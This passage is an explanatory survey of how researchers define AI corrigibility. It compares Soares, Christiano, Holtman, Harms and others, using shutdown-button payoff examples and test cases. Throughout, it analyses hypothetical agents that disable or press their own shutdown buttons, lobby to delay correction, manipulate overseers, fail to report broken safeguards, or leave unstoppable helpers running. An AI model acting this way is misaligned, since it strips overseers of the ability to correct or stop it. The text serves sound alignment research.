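# Defining Corrigibility: Rival Definitions and a Common Framework for Comparing Proposals

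## What corrigibility is for, and why a definition matters

An artificial agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by its overseers, including shutdown, without manipulating them. The word comes from ordinary English, where an incorrigible person never changes in response to criticism. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a report on research directions, compares the off switch to an employer's power to end such a person's contract. The technical sense dates from October 2014, when *New paper* (2014), a notice from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced the report *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues. They asked whether anyone could build a powerful system that has no incentive to resist when its programmers try to fix its goals, and concluded that nobody yet knew how.

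Such a system is desirable because programmers will probably get a complicated goal wrong on the first attempt. With ordinary software this matters little, because they can stop the program and change it. Corrigibility is meant to keep correction possible when the system is capable enough to interfere. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents it as an alternative to writing all of human morality into a machine. Developers instead aim for a system that stays open to correction, and fix other errors as they appear.

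Corrigibility is not a complete safety plan. An agent that accepts every correction can still do serious damage before anyone thinks to correct it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that such an agent can also block its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of another action. Corrigibility may also make agents less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that corrigibility will one day conflict with the wish to deploy agents that work on their own.

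Most of the theory uses a few terms from economics and decision theory. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does given what it observes. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes that better meet the agent's goals. The expected utility of a policy is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is under that policy. An expected utility maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Most of the problems with corrigibility arise because the utility function need not depend on the people who built the agent, or on what they would say if they saw what it was doing.

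### The incentive to resist correction

Suppose an agent has a single task. It receives a payoff of 10 if it finishes the task and 0 if it is shut down first. The overseer will press a shutdown button with probability 0.3, but the agent can first disable the button, which lowers its payoff by 1.

If the agent leaves the button alone, it finishes the task seven times in ten, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If it disables the button, it always finishes, and its utility is 10 − 1 = 9. The agent disables the button because shutdown scores 0 on a utility function that measures the task, not because it fears death or is hostile towards the overseer.

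An obvious remedy is to pay the agent for shutting down. Suppose that pressing its own button also costs the agent 1. Its expected utility then depends on the payment as follows:

| Payment for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Press the button itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 10.6 | 9 | 11 |

With a reward of 12, the agent presses the button itself and leaves the task undone. Soares and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an agent that can't reach its button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

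They also prove that for any costly action that makes a press less likely, there is a payment below which the agent will take that action. Likewise, for any costly action that makes a press more likely, there is a payment above which the agent will take it. In this example, their formula puts the threshold for disabling the button at about 6.67 and the threshold for pressing it at about 11.43. Between those values the agent leaves the button alone, but only because of the cost of tampering. If that cost falls from 1 to 0.1, the safe range shrinks to roughly 9.67 to 10.14. A very capable agent can tamper at almost no cost, so the payment has to be almost exactly 10. The payment also has to change as the agent's prospects change. If the task becomes worth 15 and tampering still costs 1, a payment of 10 is too low, and disabling the button (14) beats leaving it alone (13.5).

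When the reward for shutting down is exactly 10, the agent is indifferent between finishing and shutting down, so it has no reason to give up any reward to tamper with the button or to keep it working. Suppose a loose wire has disabled the button, and reattaching it would reduce the agent's reward by 0.01. If the agent repairs the wire, it gets 9.99 whether or not the overseer presses the button. If it doesn't, it finishes the task and gets 10, so it leaves the wire loose. Soares and colleagues show that the same thing happens under a more flexible scheme that adjusts the shutdown reward to the agent's prospects. The agent still won't give up any reward, however small, to keep its shutdown mechanism working.

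Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and the incentive to resist it extends to changes of goal. An agent that learns its programmers meant to give it a different utility function will still judge the proposed change by its current one, and so will judge it to be bad. Understanding that the programmers made a mistake gives the agent no reason to help them fix it, and may give it a reason to hide the discrepancy.

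### How general is the incentive?

The button example assumes its answer, because the agent cares about only one task. The claim that most capable agents would share the incentive rests on an older argument. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument from microeconomic theory that almost any efficient goal-directed system would try to improve itself, protect its goals from change, gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to. Nick Bostrom later restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

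The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, breaks the application to shutdown into steps:

1. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent would improve its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself.
2. Therefore agents with those goals are likely to pursue self-preservation in those situations.
3. Therefore they are likely to avoid shutdown, since avoiding shutdown is a special case of self-preservation.

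Thorstad objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it achieve a goal. An agent can have many goals at once. Survival may serve one of them without serving the agent's goals as a whole, because the others may include respect for human preferences or human welfare, which can conflict with survival. The argument therefore needs assumptions about which goals the agent has and how much weight it gives each one.

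Suppose the agent in the button example also cares about its overseer's wishes, and counts disabling the button as a loss of 5. Disabling it then yields 4 and leaving it alone still yields 7, so the agent leaves it alone. If the loss is only 1, disabling the button yields 8, so the agent disables it. Both agents respect their overseer and would find survival useful, but they differ in how much weight they give the overseer's wishes.

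Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes the same point about money. Money helps with nearly everything a person might want to do, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they value other things too. He adds that the conclusion is too weak for the use many writers make of it. To show that AI threatens human survival, they must show that the agent would avoid shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to catastrophe. A catastrophe would be terrible for most goals that involve people at all, so they must assume either that the agent puts no value on human welfare or that something else it values can outweigh the loss. Neither assumption follows from the premise that survival is useful.

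Even an agent with one goal may gain nothing by continuing to run. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the ordinary cases, in which the task is complete or another system can take over. It also distinguishes an incentive to avoid shutdown from actual resistance, which requires a policy that acts on the incentive and an available action that would work.

Christian Tarsney (2025) comes closest to replying in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which he wrote in response to an earlier paper by Thorstad and related work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney asks what an agent would do if its utility function were drawn at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any utility function, and it must almost never produce an agent that values all outcomes equally. A destroyed agent can do nothing more, so exactly one prospect remains open to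 it. A surviving agent can usually get that same prospect by doing nothing, and it also has other options. When it can, survival is never worse and sometimes better, so a randomly drawn agent is more likely than not to choose it. Often the agent strictly prefers survival and will accept some risk to survive.

This meets part of Thorstad's objection. Tarsney's utility function ranks final outcomes with everything the agent cares about already included, so the complaint that the proof looks at one goal at a time no longer applies. But the proof is general because it assumes ignorance of the agent's goals, and developers know something about the goals they train into a system. If training makes some regard for an overseer's wishes likely, the draw no longer favors all outcomes equally. The proof also relies on the claim that an agent that survives could get the same prospect by doing nothing,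 which holds only if outcomes don't include how the agent survived. For an agent that minds having defied an order, disabling the button and then doing nothing is a different outcome from shutting down.

Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any of the reward functions that perform best in training. He replies that a system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it never encountered one in training.

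Tarsney claims only a partial vindication. Real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and in those cases his results often don't determine which option a random agent would take. He thinks the results are more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Thorstad seems right that resistance to shutdown does not follow from capability alone, but it is much less clear that this makes corrigibility less worth having. Overseers want to shut an agent down when they suspect that its goals, or the weights on them, are wrong, and in those cases they can't count on its respect for their wishes to keep it from resisting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is similarly cautious. It says that corrigibility need not arise by default, and that there is some reason to expect it won't, though an agent trained to be corrigible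 might remain so in new situations.

### The four criteria of 2015

Soares and colleagues did not offer a formula for the property they wanted. They gave a list, and they presented it as a minimum:

- The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the failure.
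- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds subsystems, and it creates new agents only if those are corrigible too.

The list requires more than obedience. The indifferent agent with the loose wire would shut down if the command reached it and would never resist shutdown, but it would not fix the button or tell anyone that the button is broken.

Soares and colleagues also explain why some natural shortcuts are inadequate, such as leaving the agent uncertain about its own goal so that it has to learn the goal from people. For example, an agent's goal might be the internal satisfaction of all humans, whatever that turns out to consist of. Its programmers expect it to stop doing anything alarming when they express dissatisfaction. Instead it investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, starts drugging them, and resists anyone who tries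 to switch it off. The agent can learn a great deal about satisfaction and still refuse correction about whether its programmers described the goal properly.

Another shortcut is to add penalties that subtract utility for deception, for blocking the button, and so on. The agent still gains if its programmers believe something false, so it has a reason to search for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception misses. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a cooling element instead of changing the heating coil. They want an agent with no incentive to search for such methods, and they think that running the search at all is a mistake, even if the programmers expect it to find nothing.

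### The case for a formal definition, and the case against

A list of criteria in English leaves hard cases open. A corrigible agent should obviously fix the loose wire if it gives up only 0.01 to do so, but it is unclear whether it should still fix the wire if it must give up 3, or 9. The criteria include a tendency to repair but don't specify how much the agent should give up for it. Soares and colleagues recognized this problem. They also saw that requiring repair "at all costs" would not solve it, because an agent under that instruction could pour its resources into repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They conceded that they were not sure what corrigible behaviour consists of.

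Eight years later, *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) still listed four things as missing: a general framework for studying the problem, a formal definition, a rigorous account of why the property matters, and an algorithm that achieves it. The first three are worth having even without the fourth. With a definition, researchers can determine whether a design succeeds rather than trade intuitions about it. They can also prove what success guarantees. Carey and Everitt show, for instance, that any agent meeting their definition leaves the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral result. Nothing comparable can be proved from the 2015 list because its terms are too loose. And if researchers state their designs in one framework, they can compare one design's failure with another's success, because both are results about the same problem.

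The choice of definition also affects what evaluators can test. The 2015 criteria forbid attempts to manipulate, so they concern the agent's intentions. Carey and Everitt define their property by the agent's behaviour and its consequences, which evaluators can check without seeing the agent's internals or assuming that it maximises a utility function. Rival definitions also differ in strictness. *Corrigibility Transformation* requires an agent to accept an update to any goal at any time, but acknowledges that a weaker requirement may be enough for some applications.

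A definition of corrigibility does not always provide a way to check whether an agent meets it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no general procedure can determine, for every agent that an attacker has arbitrarily altered, whether the agent is still safe. The check becomes possible when it covers only a limited number of steps.

Formalising early may also be a mistake. If corrigibility is a simple and natural idea, it may be better to convey it through many examples than to define it with a formula, and to train systems on the idea itself. Mathematics rarely captures such an idea exactly. Once researchers have an explicit metric, they tend to focus on it and can miss a better concept close by. For example, indifference is precise and removes the incentive to tamper, but someone who defined corrigibility as indifference would have no term for the agent's failure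 to mention the loose wire.

People who share this worry still have a reason to do the mathematics. Anyone working from intuition alone can slip into picturing a corrigible machine as a helpful human servant who would naturally report a broken switch, and so assume the good behaviour that the design was supposed to explain. A toy model contains only what its author put in. For example, it takes subtracting 0.01 from 10 to see what is wrong with "It doesn't mind whether you switch it off" as a description of a safe agent. Soares and colleagues expected the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning to look nothing like their own framework, but they still thought that everyone would be safer with a formal one.

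## The competing definitions of corrigibility

The term "corrigibility" predates its definitions. In May 2014 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who co-wrote the 2015 report, asked on Facebook for help naming a property that he and his colleagues had been discussing. Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, suggested "corrigible reasoning".

Soares and colleagues then published two lists of requirements but did not define corrigibility. The first was their four criteria in English. The second gave five requirements for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button, most of which they could state mathematically. They considered the requirements necessary but perhaps not sufficient, which led other researchers to add more. Researchers who wanted proofs worked on the shutdown button, while those who wanted to describe a trustworthy assistant extended the English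 criteria. The founders' position also shifted. A later reference page, which researchers usually attribute to Yudkowsky, no longer included among the core requirements that the agent repair its shutdown button, because programmers might prefer an agent that is passive about its own shutdown to one that helps with it.

Popular usage varies too. In Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate Max Harms vs Jeremy Gillen*, the host describes a corrigible superintelligence as one that stays obedient to new instructions from humans. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* defines corrigibility as a tendency for AIs to let humans change their values. A system that follows every new order but protects its values from retraining would meet only the first definition.

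### Christiano's broad disposition

Paul Christiano (2017), in a post also titled *Corrigibility*, said that he was using the word "in the broadest possible sense". He wanted AI systems that would help him to:

- work out whether he had built the right AI, and correct his mistakes if he hadn't;
- stay informed about what the AI does, without unpleasant surprises;
- make better decisions and get clearer about his own preferences;
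- gain resources and keep effective control of them;
- make sure that his AI systems go on doing all of this.

He ended the list with "and so on", and called an agent corrigible if it has these properties.

Christiano expects corrigibility to come from the overseer's own preferences in agents he calls act-based, which serve what the overseer wants in the short term. One thing overseers want is to be able to correct the agent. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent turns off because the overseer prefers it off. Nobody has to set a shutdown reward at exactly 10, as in the button example, and the agent doesn't need to learn anything new from the press. By the same reasoning, it would reattach the loose wire, since almost any overseer would want a working button.

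The agent needs to predict what its overseer would object to, which Christiano thinks is fairly easy. An agent doesn't need an accurate model of human values to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press "off", or that they don't want it to lie to them. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to devise one that does, so an agent capable of elaborate deception should be able to recognise that its overseer would disapprove.

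Christiano's most influential claim is that a sufficiently corrigible agent will tend to become more corrigible. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If an agent has a distorted copy of its overseer's preferences, its successors will inherit the distortion or make it worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Developers would then only need to get close enough for this process to start. Christiano calls this range of starting points a broad basin of attraction, and he compares a corrigible system to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

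This doesn't hold for an agent that accepts correction only as a means to long-term goals it happens to share with the overseer. Christiano says that if those goals diverge even slightly, the agent and overseer become adversaries and the agent is no longer corrigible.

Critics have disputed both the ease of prediction and the basin. *The limits of corrigibility*, a reply to Christiano's work, argues that outside a few simple examples, a strong form of corrigibility requires solving the problem of what humans value, and that this matters more as the AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. Manipulation illustrates the difficulty. One critic imagined an AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable one-hour conversation, and concluded that no list of forbidden behaviours could be complete. Christiano replied that the agent can ask whether he would want it to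 choose its actions to make him value something without his knowledge. He would say no, however pleasant the conversation. This answer handles covert persuasion, but it helps less when a listener asks for an explanation of a subject and every possible explanation would change their mind in some direction.

The basin claim also has a gap, because an agent may want its approximation improved without knowing where it is wrong, and nobody can reliably measure corrigibility, partly because it depends on motives. Christiano accepts that some small changes to a mind would destroy its corrigibility, and says the design has to keep successors away from them. He also says that corrigibility learned through training does not itself protect against failures of that training. He put the odds at perhaps 50–50 that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people could articulate in advance and that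 would matter for analysing AI systems.

### Holtman's six properties

Koen Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, starts from the shutdown button and asks what he can prove. The agent has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that describes how it should behave after a press. The designer combines them into one function U, which should have these properties:

1. If someone presses the button, U gives the agent an incentive to behave as U_S prescribes.
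2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent maximises U_N.
6. U gives it an incentive to maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for shutdown to be at least minimally successful.

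Soares and colleagues wrote the first five, and proved that the designs they considered fail the fourth. Holtman added the sixth.

Holtman's running example is a car factory whose agent can build ten cars per time step. A petrol car earns the agent 2 until the public presses a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public will decide against petrol cars and press the button after six steps. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a later press. If lobbying once delays the press by one step, the agent loses 2 now and gains 10 later, ignoring discounting, because in the extra step it makes petrol cars worth 20 instead of electric cars worth 10. In Holtman's simulations, the uncorrected agent lobbies whenever it can. When each lobbying action delays the press by at least 1.5 steps, the public never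 presses the button within the factory's 25-step lifetime.

Holtman fixes this with a one-time adjustment when someone presses the button. The agent receives the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, minus the utility it now expects under U_S. Its expected total is then the same whether or not the button is pressed, so it stops lobbying, even in a simulation where a single action could delay the press by five steps.

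The sixth property needs a separate term. Suppose something will destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars after the button press, and the agent can prevent this by giving up one car. The adjusted agent won't do so, because before the press it plans as if the press would never come. Holtman therefore adds a large penalty for any state in which an agent pursuing U_S could achieve almost nothing. With this penalty, the agent gives up the car to protect its ability to build electric cars later.

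Holtman's proof shows that before a press the full agent acts exactly as one with only the normal goal and the maintenance penalty would, and afterwards exactly as one with only U_S would. Among other conditions, the proof requires that the agent be able to keep its reward function intact while still doing what scores best. Holtman gives two examples in which it can't. If an unstoppable weasel chews through the wiring, no agent can be corrigible. If a magical cat offers six extra petrol cars in exchange for removing the adjustment, the agent accepts, though it turns down four. An extra penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the offer needed to 5,006 cars. But a very large penalty also makes the agent easier to blackmail, because anyone who threatens to alter its reward function can extract a small payment even if the threat isn't very credible.

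### Harms's empowered principal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, thinks such lists describe symptoms of one simpler property. In his 2024 definition, an agent is corrigible when it robustly acts to empower its principal (the person or group in charge of it) to freely fix its flaws. The flaws may be in its structure, thoughts or actions, and fixing an action includes fixing the action's consequences. The agent should take particular care not to create problems the principal didn't foresee.

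By Harms's definitions, people have power over some part of the world if their values shape it through their actions. They act freely if nobody else controls their values or their thinking. An agent is robust if it keeps serving its purpose when damaged. For example, when a robust factory for spacecraft parts is sabotaged, it makes sound parts more slowly, or stops and raises the alarm, but never ships defective parts.

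He illustrates his formal measure with a queen, Alice, whose servants bring her food. She values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. The servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. Her meals are then worth 44.5 on average. If her orders came from randomly chosen tastes instead, her meals would be worth 13.3. The difference, about 31, is her power over her diet. With servants who always follow orders, it rises to about 57. If the servants instead read her face and always bring her favourite, her meals are better still, but her power is zero because her orders make no difference.

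In general, Harms scores outcomes by some set of values v and compares two averages:

power = (average score when the person acts on v) − (average score when the person acts on their actual values)

In both averages the person's actual values are drawn at random, independently of v, from a fixed distribution that favours simple values. He then averages over v as well. The reason for separating actions from actual values is that an AI which ignores people's instructions and works from its own reading of their minds should get no credit. An AI policy's *empowerment* is the amount by which it raises the person's expected power compared with doing nothing, and the full measure is:

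corrigibility = empowerment × similarity

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. It compares the values the principal is likely to have under the policy with those they would have had if the AI had done nothing, so an AI that increases people's power by brainwashing them scores badly.

Harms warned from the start that the formula was certainly wrong. The similarity term penalises an AI for teaching its principal the history of philosophy, and for protecting the principal from manipulation by someone else. The formula doesn't specify what the agent should do if the principal dies. Under his extension of the formula to many time steps, an agent might refuse to shut down because shutting down would deprive the principal of a useful servant later.

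In 2025 he conceded something worse. Suppose a person is equally likely to love pizza or cake, scores the favourite at 100 and the other at 0, and would score poison at −100. Consider two AIs:

| | Person acts on v | Person acts on actual values | Measured power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves whatever the person orders | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Serves the order if it conflicts with the person's actual tastes, and poison if it matches them | 0 | −100 | 100 |

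The poisoner scores twice as high because poisoning people whose orders match their tastes lowers the second average, which the formula subtracts, by more than it lowers the first. But people normally order what they like, so in practice this AI poisons nearly everyone. Harms himself says the formula rewards an agent for ruining the universe. He considered dropping the subtraction, but then an AI with ambiguous instructions might gather power while waiting for clearer ones. He now recommends discarding the formula except as a cautionary tale.

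Harms also revised his view of the basin of attraction, which he had adopted from Christiano. An agent may behave almost corrigibly without having a design that is close to a corrigible one. Perhaps no neural network can be perfectly corrigible, and the last improvement would require a completely different kind of system that small adjustments would never reach. Developers may also remove the warning signs they can see without fixing the underlying fault. Harms still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target, but he now thinks the plan needs a much better theory of how minds work.

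### Four choices behind the definitions

These definitions differ on whether corrigibility concerns what an agent does, what its goals reward or what it is trying to achieve. Holtman defines it by incentives, so he can check a design by examining its utility function. Christiano defines it by what the agent is trying to do. Harms describes a motive in English, but his formula measures only the effects of a policy. Carey and Everitt's definition, shutdown instructability, covers only behaviour and its consequences, but an agent that behaves well today may do so for reasons that won't last. Incentives explain more than behaviour does, but only if the agent has a utility function that someone can write down, and present-day language models don't come with one.

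Researchers also disagree about which corrections count. The shutdown button was meant as a simple example, and some of the people behind the 2015 work have since said they somewhat regret choosing it. They wanted to understand how an agent could let people keep adjusting its preferences, without disabling the adjustment mechanism or manipulating the people. Holtman's button is more general than an off switch, since pressing it in the car factory switches the agent to making electric cars, but the designers must specify the new goal in advance. Christiano and Harms want the agent to accept corrections that nobody has thought of yet, and *Corrigibility Transformation* also requires this.

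Definitions also differ on whether an agent can be corrigible by itself. Holtman's proofs concern an agent in a given world, where people may press the button for good or bad reasons. Christiano and Harms treat corrigibility as a relationship, because someone has to end up in control. If developers measure success by how closely the agent's goal matches the human's, an agent can score very well by gradually persuading people to want what it already wants. Definitions that include the human can rule this out, but they also make the agent's corrigibility depend on the human's competence. Shutdown instructability requires a human who asks for shutdown at the right times, and non-obstruction depends on how the human would have fared with different values.

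Including the human also raises the question of which human. In the discussion under Christiano's post, one reader asked whether corrigibility would prevent AIs from making binding agreements, since humans who stay in control could override any commitment. Someone replied that an AI enforcing a treaty between two parties couldn't be open to correction by either one, and suggested making it corrigible by a court, which leaves the problem of designing the court.

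Lastly, proposals differ on whether corrigibility is a safeguard on an agent with some other purpose or the agent's whole purpose. Holtman describes a safety layer that developers can add to any utility maximiser. Harms wants corrigibility to be the agent's only goal, a plan he calls "corrigibility as singular target" (CAST). In an interview by Wilbin, he argues that an agent told both to cure cancer and to be corrigible has a reason to resist correction whenever it gets in the way of the cure. An agent whose only goal is corrigibility has no such conflict, and would work on the cure because its principal asked. Harms compares adding safeguards one at a time to growing an animal's organs separately and then stitching them together. But an agent with no values except corrigibility would also be amoral, and he calls his own plan extremely dangerous. Christiano's position is somewhere between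 Holtman's and Harms's. He hopes that agents will learn corrigibility together with other useful habits of reasoning, through human supervision of each step.

### Three test cases

An agent may obey any shutdown request but persuade its operator never to make one. It may press its own shutdown button. Or it may shut down when asked, after building a helper that continues its work. In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict inferred from the definition. The other verdicts come from the papers, which discuss these or closely similar cases.

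| Case | Christiano | Holtman | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the operator never to ask | Not corrigible if the persuasion is manipulative; corrigible if it is honest help that the operator wants* | Not corrigible if its goal rewards preventing a press; corrigible if that is only a side effect* | Not corrigible |
| Presses its own button | Not corrigible, unless the operator would want it to* | Not corrigible if its goal rewards pressing; corrigible if it is merely indifferent* | Not corrigible, unless it has found a fault in itself and reports it* |
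| Leaves a helper running | Not corrigible, unless the operator wants the helper to continue* | Not corrigible | Not corrigible |

All the definitions rule out the obvious version of each case. They differ in the exceptions they allow, which show what is central to each definition.

An agent that persuades its operator is the hardest case. Holtman's lobbying agent fails because it gains from delaying the button press. His adjustment removes that gain, but an agent may have other reasons to influence people. The operator can also interfere with the factory in other ways, for example by cutting off its supplies, so an agent that is indifferent to a press may still benefit from a docile operator. If it secures its supplies by persuading her to trust it completely, she may never press the button, even though U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press. This agent satisfies a strict reading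 of the second property.

Harms's formula detects some forms of manipulation. If the agent makes a person order pizza regardless of what she values, her orders no longer reflect her values and her measured power is zero. If it changes what she values, similarity falls. But the formula can't distinguish manipulation from education. Suppose the agent shows the operator accurate evidence that it is working safely, and she reasonably decides to leave it running. Christiano's definition would count this as help with making decisions, while Harms's formula could penalise it because she now values something different. Harms thinks an agent should avoid directing people's attention in ways that prevent them from thinking about what they want to, even if everything it says is true. That seems the right distinction, but nobody has turned it into a working measure.

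An agent with no incentive to press its own button may still press it, as Holtman's simulation shows. The simulated agent can press or disable the button. It leaves the button alone if doing either would reduce car production by 1%, and presses or disables it if that would raise production by 1%. If production would stay the same, the agent may do either or neither. Pressing the button in that case doesn't break the third property, because the agent had no incentive to press it. Holtman doesn't consider this good enough in practice and wants designers to make tampering take effort. He suggests that the agent keep its normal goal only while it receives signed messages from a control centre. People can then press the button by stopping the messages, which makes the agent switch to U_S. To disable the button, the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key.

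For Christiano, whether the agent is right to press the button depends on what the overseer would want. Pressing it is helpful if the agent notices that it is malfunctioning and the overseer would want it to stop, but an agent that presses it to escape a tedious task fails. Harms discusses an agent that already knows its principal will probably want it to shut down. Under his formula, the agent still waits to be asked, because if it stopped early it couldn't respond if she asked for something else. His spacecraft factory example suggests that an agent that finds itself damaged may stop without being asked, as long as it tells someone.

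Holtman's mathematics doesn't settle the helper case, even though it looks easiest because Holtman includes it as a property and Harms wants people to control whether any child agents continue. In one simulation, the agent can build a second assembly line run by a helper. With the maintenance penalty, it builds only a helper it can stop, because unwanted petrol cars would score badly under U_S. But if the helper builds only petrol engines, U_S doesn't count them, and the agent has no reason to include a way to stop the helper. Holtman's proof therefore assumes the fourth property. He expects that capable agents will usually keep control of their helpers anyway, because they may need to give them different work later.

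He also shows why it is hard to define a helper. The agent might start and subsidise a hobby club whose members enjoy building engines for its cars. When someone presses the button, the agent should probably stop the subsidy. It is less clear whether it should also disband the club, or stop the members from starting another one with their own money. Christiano's definition would leave this to the overseer, who may not have considered it.

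### Whether a formal property earns the word

In 2021 Holtman published a survey of how people were using "corrigibility". He described the drift in meaning as "linguistic entropy" and said he had largely stopped using the word in his technical papers. The discussion below the survey turned to his own earlier use of the word.

Yudkowsky, who had seen only the abstract of Holtman's 2020 paper, said its claims were very large and that he would be very surprised if the paper fulfilled them. Alex Turner, who had proposed his own definition in terms of people's ability to modify an agent's policy, agreed after reading about six pages. He thought Holtman was using "corrigible" to mean that an agent satisfied a formal property, which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. Turner himself wrote POWER in capitals for a quantity he had defined and "power" for the ordinary idea,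 then argued separately that the quantity was a reasonable stand-in for the idea.

The critics object to more than Holtman's choice of words. Holtman says in his abstract that he shows how to add corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced agents, and he describes a corrigible agent as one that won't resist authorised attempts to change its goals. A reader could easily take this as a claim about how real systems will behave. Turner objected that a real system would first have to identify the event "someone has pressed the button" in its own model of the world. A sensor that reports only 0 or 1 can't distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Turner agreed that a corrigible agent wouldn't try to influence the button, but he thought this was only one part of corrigibility. He didn't think specifying indifference would reliably produce the rest.

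Holtman replied that he had followed normal mathematical practice. He took a term from an earlier paper, listed the properties he meant by it, and proved that a design had those properties under stated conditions. Five of the six properties came from the paper that introduced the word, so when he wrote the first version in 2019, he assumed readers would connect the two. He had also said in the abstract that his result applied to a large set of non-hostile universes, and he thought nobody could provide a proof covering every circumstance. He wanted the agent to stop after any press, even one by a rock, because he didn't trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in an emergency. He accepted that this would occasionally stop the agent by accident.

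They also disagreed about testing. Holtman argued that developers could test a system thoroughly under certain conditions and then keep it in those conditions, for instance by keeping a factory agent inside its factory and keeping unfamiliar technology out. Turner doubted that people would survive the testing if the system was advanced enough, or that they could stop the world around it from changing.

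Holtman is right about the body of his paper, where a reader can check each use of "corrigible" against the six properties, but Turner is right about the abstract, which many people will read without the list. Holtman himself provides some of the best evidence that the properties don't capture the ordinary idea of corrigibility. In the second version of the paper, he mentions later work in which he found an agent that provably satisfies all six but is still less corrigible than people would ideally like.

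## Early proposals and why their results could not be compared

Holtman's six properties followed about ten years of attempts to design an agent that lets people stop it. Some researchers achieved their aims in the models they chose, while Soares and colleagues proved that their own 2015 design did not achieve theirs. The models differ so much that nobody could compare the results. Researchers also used different names. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, found that MIRI called the problem error-tolerant design in one research agenda, Soares and colleagues called it corrigibility, and DeepMind studied a related problem as safe interruptibility.

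### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts with an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. Someone keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up the AI if it turns against people. Before turning against people, a capable AI would take control of the explosives or of the person holding the detonator. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives go off. An indifferent AI that turned against people would probably leave the explosives alone, because a plan that ignores them is simpler and less likely to fail.

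Armstrong's method ties the detonation to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and adjusts the AI's utility function so that the AI expects the same utility whether or not the explosives go off. Suppose that just before the measurement the AI expects a utility of 100 if they don't go off and 5 if they do. Adding 95 to every outcome in which they go off makes the two averages equal. Armstrong proves that before the measurement the AI makes the same choices whatever the odds of detonation.

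A programmer could get the same behaviour by making the AI certain that the explosives will never go off. *AI indifference through utility manipulation* advises against this because the AI would believe something impossible, and a very intelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs. Since it would still prefer one result to the other, it might change them back.

Armstrong was less confident about an AI that rewrites its own goals. He expected it to keep the adjustment unless it had a reason not to, such as a rival threatening to destroy any AI with an adjusted goal. The AI might also place more value on turning against people in situations where the measurement never happens, which would defeat the purpose of the adjustment.

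Nobody in this model decides whether to stop the AI. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, came closer to the human case by studying agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may have a reason to manipulate the process, because it is still pursuing its current values while it learns new ones. Armstrong gave an example of an indifferent agent that avoids the problem. He was also a co-author of the 2015 report in which Soares and colleagues applied indifference to a shutdown button. Their model has three steps:

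1. The agent takes a first action, a1.
2. The programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent observes which.
3. The agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down.

If nobody presses the button, the agent receives its normal utility, U_N. If someone does, it receives the shutdown utility, U_S, plus a compensation term that depends on its first action:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press, a1] − E[U_S | press, a1]

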